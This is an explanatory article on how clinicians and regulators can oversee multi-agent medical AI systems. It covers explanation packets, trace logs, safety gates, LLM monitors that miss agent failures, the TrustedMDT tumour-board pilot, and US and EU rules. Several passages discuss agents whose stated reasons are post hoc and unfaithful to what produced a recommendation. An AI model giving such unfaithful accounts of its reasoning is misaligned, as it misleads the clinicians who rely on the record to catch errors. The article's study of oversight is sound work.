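A physician who notices that a team of agents has overlooked a patient's asthma still needs a way to stop the adenosine. Collaco and colleagues found that none of the nine systems they examined clearly explained how a clinician would supervise the agents, validate their work or intervene. Once a user makes a request, the systems can produce an answer without needing further human involvement.

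The finding is based on the developers' papers, so some of the systems may have controls that the papers don't mention. Proofs of concept also need controls less, because no patient depends on them. But regulators treat human oversight of high-risk AI as an enforceable safety requirement, and a developer who adds it late may find that the system never stored the information an overseer needs.

Some systems oversee agents but have no structured explanations of individual cases. Collaco and colleagues describe one example, the Compliance Agentic Model, a 2025 proposal that relies on audits, policy enforcement and supervisory monitoring. A supervisor might learn that an agent had broken a rule about access to records, but not why it had recommended a particular drug.

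### What a checkable record holds

Collaco and colleagues want explanations that people can verify. They ask for citations that lead to the exact passage, preserved tool outputs, a log of how each step depends on earlier ones, and a display of any uncertainty or disagreement. Anyone who investigates a case later would also need the changes of answer and the model versions. For the woman with palpitations, the record might include these invented entries:

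| Item | Entry | What a reviewer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Source passage | The guideline's table row on adenosine and airway disease | Whether the report overstates the warning |
| Tool output | The complete search results, as the search engine returned them | Whether the agent's summary left anything out |
| Dependency | The specialist used the retrieval agent's summary, not the original record | Whether an omission in the summary could have reached the proposal |
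| Dissent | The critic's objection to adenosine and the specialist's reply | Whether the reply answers the objection |
| Change of answer | Adenosine at step 4, verapamil at step 7 | What arrived between the two |
| Model version | The exact model and instructions behind each agent | Whether the hospital's earlier tests apply |

A record of which steps depend on which is most useful when something turns out to be wrong. If a blood result belonged to another patient, the log shows which later steps received it and which can be kept. To test whether the result influenced the steps that received it, the hospital must rerun the case without it, which it can do only if it has kept the inputs and can still run the same models.

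Model versions matter because a supplier can replace the model behind an agent without changing the agent's name. If a hospital tests a system in March and the supplier replaces the model in June, the hospital has no test results for the version it is now using.

*TumorBoard* (2026), a design for brain-tumour care, lets agents add conclusions in a separate layer but doesn't let them change the source evidence. For each event in the patient's history, a curator records when it happened, when someone documented it, where the information came from and how certain it is. If a corrected scan report replaces an earlier one, a link connects the two. An agent that wrongly concludes a tumour has grown can still mislead the other agents, but a radiologist can find the original report.

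Few people have designed such records with physicians in mind. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) describes earlier work on traces as mainly a tool for debugging, evaluation and diagnosing failures. A physician in an emergency department may have only a minute to read a log that an engineer could study for an afternoon. It is not yet safe to rely on another model to read the log instead. The same paper cites research by Deshpande and colleagues in which leading language models were unreliable at finding and diagnosing failures in agents' traces. MedAgentAudit's auditor also missed some failures that clinical experts found.

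### A packet for each case, gates for the workflow

Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency in Agentic AI*, propose a standard record called the Minimal Explanation Packet. Chaduvula and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, define its three parts:

- the explanation itself, such as a reasoning trace or a summary of tool calls
- the evidence and context, such as the user's request, retrieved documents, tool outputs and changes of state
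- signals of how reliable the explanation is, such as flags for broken rules or the result of running the case again

In the verapamil case, the first part would hold the sentence about asthma, and the second would hold the guideline passage and the patient's record. The third might show that five reruns all produced the same answer, verapamil.

The third part makes the packet more than a log, but its value depends on which test the developers choose. Five matching reruns show only that the answer is stable. Rerunning the case without the asthma and the inhaler would test the stated reason. The packet's definition allows such reruns but doesn't require them.

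The available methods are also weakest for teams of agents. In their survey, Raza and colleagues find major gaps in methods for attributing a result to particular agents and for communicating uncertainty.

*LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Clinical Workflows* (Yao and Yu, 2026) surveys "AI hospitals", systems in which agents with explicit roles pass a shared state to one another, use health records or guidelines, and operate with safety gates and audit-ready logs. Yao and Yu argue that researchers should compare whole workflows, because evidence and accountability pass from agent to agent at each handoff. Their evaluation covers safety, process, outcomes and operations. *A Survey on LLM-based Multi-Agent AI Hospital*, apparently an earlier version of the paper, gives patient throughput and computing costs as examples of operations.

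The survey also sets out six Integration Readiness Levels, which control how much autonomy a system gets as it moves from a sandbox to deployment. The earlier version ties them to required logs and pass criteria.

A safety gate is a checkpoint that can block the next action. A hospital could put one before every drug order, where a program compares the drug with the diseases in the patient's record. The gate would stop the adenosine even if all five agents had missed the asthma, and it wouldn't need to explain anything. But it would have to read the record itself, because if it read the retrieval agent's summary instead, it would miss the asthma too.

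A packet helps someone reconstruct a decision, but a person has to read it in time for it to prevent an injection. A gate can prevent the injection only if its designers foresaw the danger. A hospital could combine the two, for instance by having a gate reject any recommendation whose packet lacks a source passage.

Neither survey's abstract mentions a test with clinicians, and Chaduvula and colleagues leave evaluation with people for future work. It is still unclear whether a packet or a readiness level would help a physician catch an error.

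### Finding the step that went wrong

Chaduvula and colleagues compared traces with feature weights as explanations of failure, though none of their tasks was medical. They began with programs that sort job advertisements into computing and non-computing jobs. When they altered the text slightly, the ranking of influential words stayed fairly stable for a simple model (a rank correlation of 0.86) but less so for a small neural network (0.61).

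They then studied agents, one running on o4-mini that handled 50 airline customer-service tasks and another running on GPT-4.1 that handled 33 tasks on the web. GPT-5 read each trace without being told whether the agent had succeeded, and flagged violations of six rules. One rule required the agent to keep a consistent account of the task's state. A medical agent would break this rule if it read at step 3 that a patient had asthma, then acted at step 8 as if the patient did not.

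On the airline tasks, GPT-5 flagged this problem in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Agents succeeded in 37.5% of runs with the flag and 73.5% of runs without it. Faulty tool calls showed the reverse pattern, with flags in 32% of failures and 45% of successes. An alarm that stopped the agent at every faulty call would have interrupted about 14 successful runs and 6 failed ones. (These percentages imply 31 successes and 19 failures, but the paper elsewhere gives 28 and 22.)

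To compare this with feature weights, Chaduvula and colleagues trained a simple model to predict success from the six flags and calculated its Shapley values. The values ranked the rules by overall importance but didn't locate the error in any particular run. The researchers conclude that explaining agents requires traces, with feature weights as a supplement.

The conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment could hardly have produced a different result. The simple model received six yes-or-no flags for each run and no information about individual steps, so its weights could not have identified a particular step. The researchers also didn't repair a flagged step to see whether the run would then succeed, and they report no human check of GPT-5's flags.

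The samples are also small. The state-tracking result is the strongest of six comparisons on 50 runs, so some of it may be luck. On the web tasks, wrong tool choices appeared only in failed runs, but only two runs succeeded. Even if wrong choices were equally common in successful and failed runs, both successes would be free of them about a quarter of the time.

### Powers to act on the record

A person can have a complete record of what a system did and still have no real control over it. *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 21 articles, warns that oversight can become procedural, with a human formally in charge but having little effect on what happens. The remedies it collects include a right to override the system and record dissent, real-time alerts, reversible actions, and human approval before critical steps.

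In the verapamil case, the agents could search guidelines without approval, because a poor search does little harm and they can repeat it. The injection would need approval because it can't be undone. Asking the physician to approve every search as well would add work but little control, and the physician might start approving requests without reading them.

Physicians need the power to correct facts, which is as important as being able to reject answers. If a physician rejects adenosine but can't add the patient's missing asthma diagnosis back to the shared summary, the next agent may propose another unsuitable drug. A correction should reach every step that depended on the mistake.

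These proposals have had little testing. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework*, drew on 58 sources, only 12 of which concerned agents under the paper's strict definition. Their framework includes human oversight, escalation and auditable documentation, and they describe it as a policy proposal that still needs prospective evaluation.

### A pilot in cancer meetings

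One hospital is trying out a team of agents in meetings where clinicians would need to oversee them. The University of Oxford's *Oxford-built multi-agent assistant for cancer care to be piloted* (2025) introduces TrustedMDT, which supports the meetings where radiologists, pathologists, surgeons and oncologists plan a patient's treatment. One agent summarises the health record, a second determines the stage of the cancer, and a third drafts treatment recommendations. Each has its own team of sub-agents. The recommendations draw on guidelines from NCCN, an American network of cancer centres, and ESMO, a European society of oncologists, according to the university's *An AI Copilot for Cancer Care, from Oxford University*.

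The system runs inside Microsoft Teams, which the hospital's staff already use for these meetings. Clinicians can add information during the discussion and question the reasons for a recommendation, and they make the final decision. The announcement doesn't specify whether they can open the sub-agents' messages, compare earlier versions of an answer or stop a single agent.

Those details would matter if, for example, the staging agent classified a bowel cancer as stage III and a surgeon then reported that a biopsy had found it in the liver. The stage would change to IV, and the treatment draft, which was based on stage III, would be out of date. A good record would show both stages and the reason for the change, and the system would either redo the draft or mark it as obsolete.

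Questioning the system also has a limit. If an agent composes its reasons only when someone asks for them, its answer is a post hoc explanation, even if the conversation feels natural. Clinicians could rely more on the reply if it quoted the stored record.

They would also have little time to read it. The university cites a Cancer Research UK review which found that teams often had less than two minutes to discuss a patient, and that missing information led to postponements in 7% of cases. At 240 words a minute, reading one of the 189-word explanations from Spitzer and colleagues' experiment would take about 47 seconds of the discussion time.

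An incomplete summary would be hard to notice at such speed. TrustedMDT runs on Microsoft's Healthcare Agent Orchestrator. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* reports 84% recall of highly important information across 71 cancer cases in the orchestrator's own evaluation. If a patient had ten such facts and the system included each independently at that rate, about 17% of summaries would contain all ten. The 84% figure was measured on Microsoft's tools, and Oxford's summarisation agent may do better or worse.

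*296P The TrustedMDT multi-agent ai copilot for tumour boards* (Soltan, Patel and Sharma, 2025) sets out a two-phase protocol. In the first phase, the researchers compare the system's output on anonymous cases with experts' decisions and physicians' preferences. In the second, clinicians at Oxford University Hospitals use the system in simulated meetings, and the researchers assess the clinicians' experience and how well the system summarises information, supports discussion and drafts plans. The hospitals' study listing, *Evaluation and simulated pilot deployment of “TrustedMDT-Copilot”*, describes the pilot deployment as simulated.

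Microsoft contributed to computing costs and data labelling but has no part in designing or running the pilot, according to the University of Oxford. The team does not appear to have published results from either phase as of early December 2026. The university expects to need further studies before the system can be considered safe for clinical practice. The public descriptions don't mention planted errors, which would show whether clinicians use their chance to question the system when it is wrong.

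### The American test

US law makes a clinician's ability to check a recommendation part of a legal test. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or guidelines.
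- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional need not rely primarily on them.

The Food and Drug Administration interprets these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, non-binding guidance that it revised in January 2026. For the fourth condition, it recommends a plain-language description of the software's purpose, inputs, logic and clinical validation. It also recommends that the software show the professional the relevant facts about the patient and identify any that are missing.

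A reasoning trace could provide part of this. The report on verapamil shows a physician the patient's asthma, the guideline and the argument that connects them. It doesn't describe how the developers validated the system or how often the system is wrong, so the trace alone would probably not satisfy the guidance.

It is unsettled whether the trace must also be faithful. The statute's test is whether a professional can review the basis that the software presents. It doesn't expressly require that basis to have produced the recommendation, so a plausible but unfaithful report might pass.

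Some systems cannot qualify for the exemption, however good their explanations are. CBM-RAG analyses X-rays, so it fails the first condition. A triage tool that advises patients directly fails the third. The guidance also excludes software for time-critical decisions, because a professional may have no time to review the basis for its advice. That exclusion would probably cover advice on a heart beating 194 times a minute. Software outside the exemption can still reach the market, but the agency can regulate it as a device.

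### The European rules

The duties in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems. These include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the device needs an outside conformity assessment. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs this assessment. Four of the Act's articles directly concern records and explanations.

| Article | What it requires | Would a reasoning trace be enough? |
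|---|---|---|
| 12, record-keeping | The system automatically logs events throughout its lifetime | No, if the trace is only the model's own account; system logs of messages and tool calls could help |
| 13, transparency | The hospital can interpret the output and receives instructions covering accuracy and limitations | No; one case's trace gives no error rate |
| 14, human oversight | People can understand the system's limits, stay alert to over-reliance, override its output and stop it | No; a trace may aid understanding but gives nobody the power to intervene |
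| 86, individual explanation | An affected person can get a clear and meaningful account of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Unsettled; a trace could supply material, but the Act sets no test of faithfulness |

The Act as adopted in 2024 set the high-risk rules to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in its Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Developers and hospitals should check the amended text before planning around the original dates.

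Article 86, the right to explanation of individual decision-making, covers only decisions based on systems listed in Annex III. Most medical AI is not on that list and is high-risk because of separate rules on products. Emergency patient triage is listed, so a patient could ask for an explanation if a hospital sent them to the back of the queue on a triage system's advice and the decision significantly affected them. Article 86 generally would not apply to a cancer plan that drew on a treatment agent, although data protection law may offer the patient other rights.

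The organisation that uses the system, such as the hospital, has the duty to explain the AI's role in the decision. The agents' messages alone can't establish that role, because the same recommendation might have settled the matter or merely confirmed what a nurse had already decided. The hospital would also need a record of what its staff saw, what they changed and why they accepted the rest.
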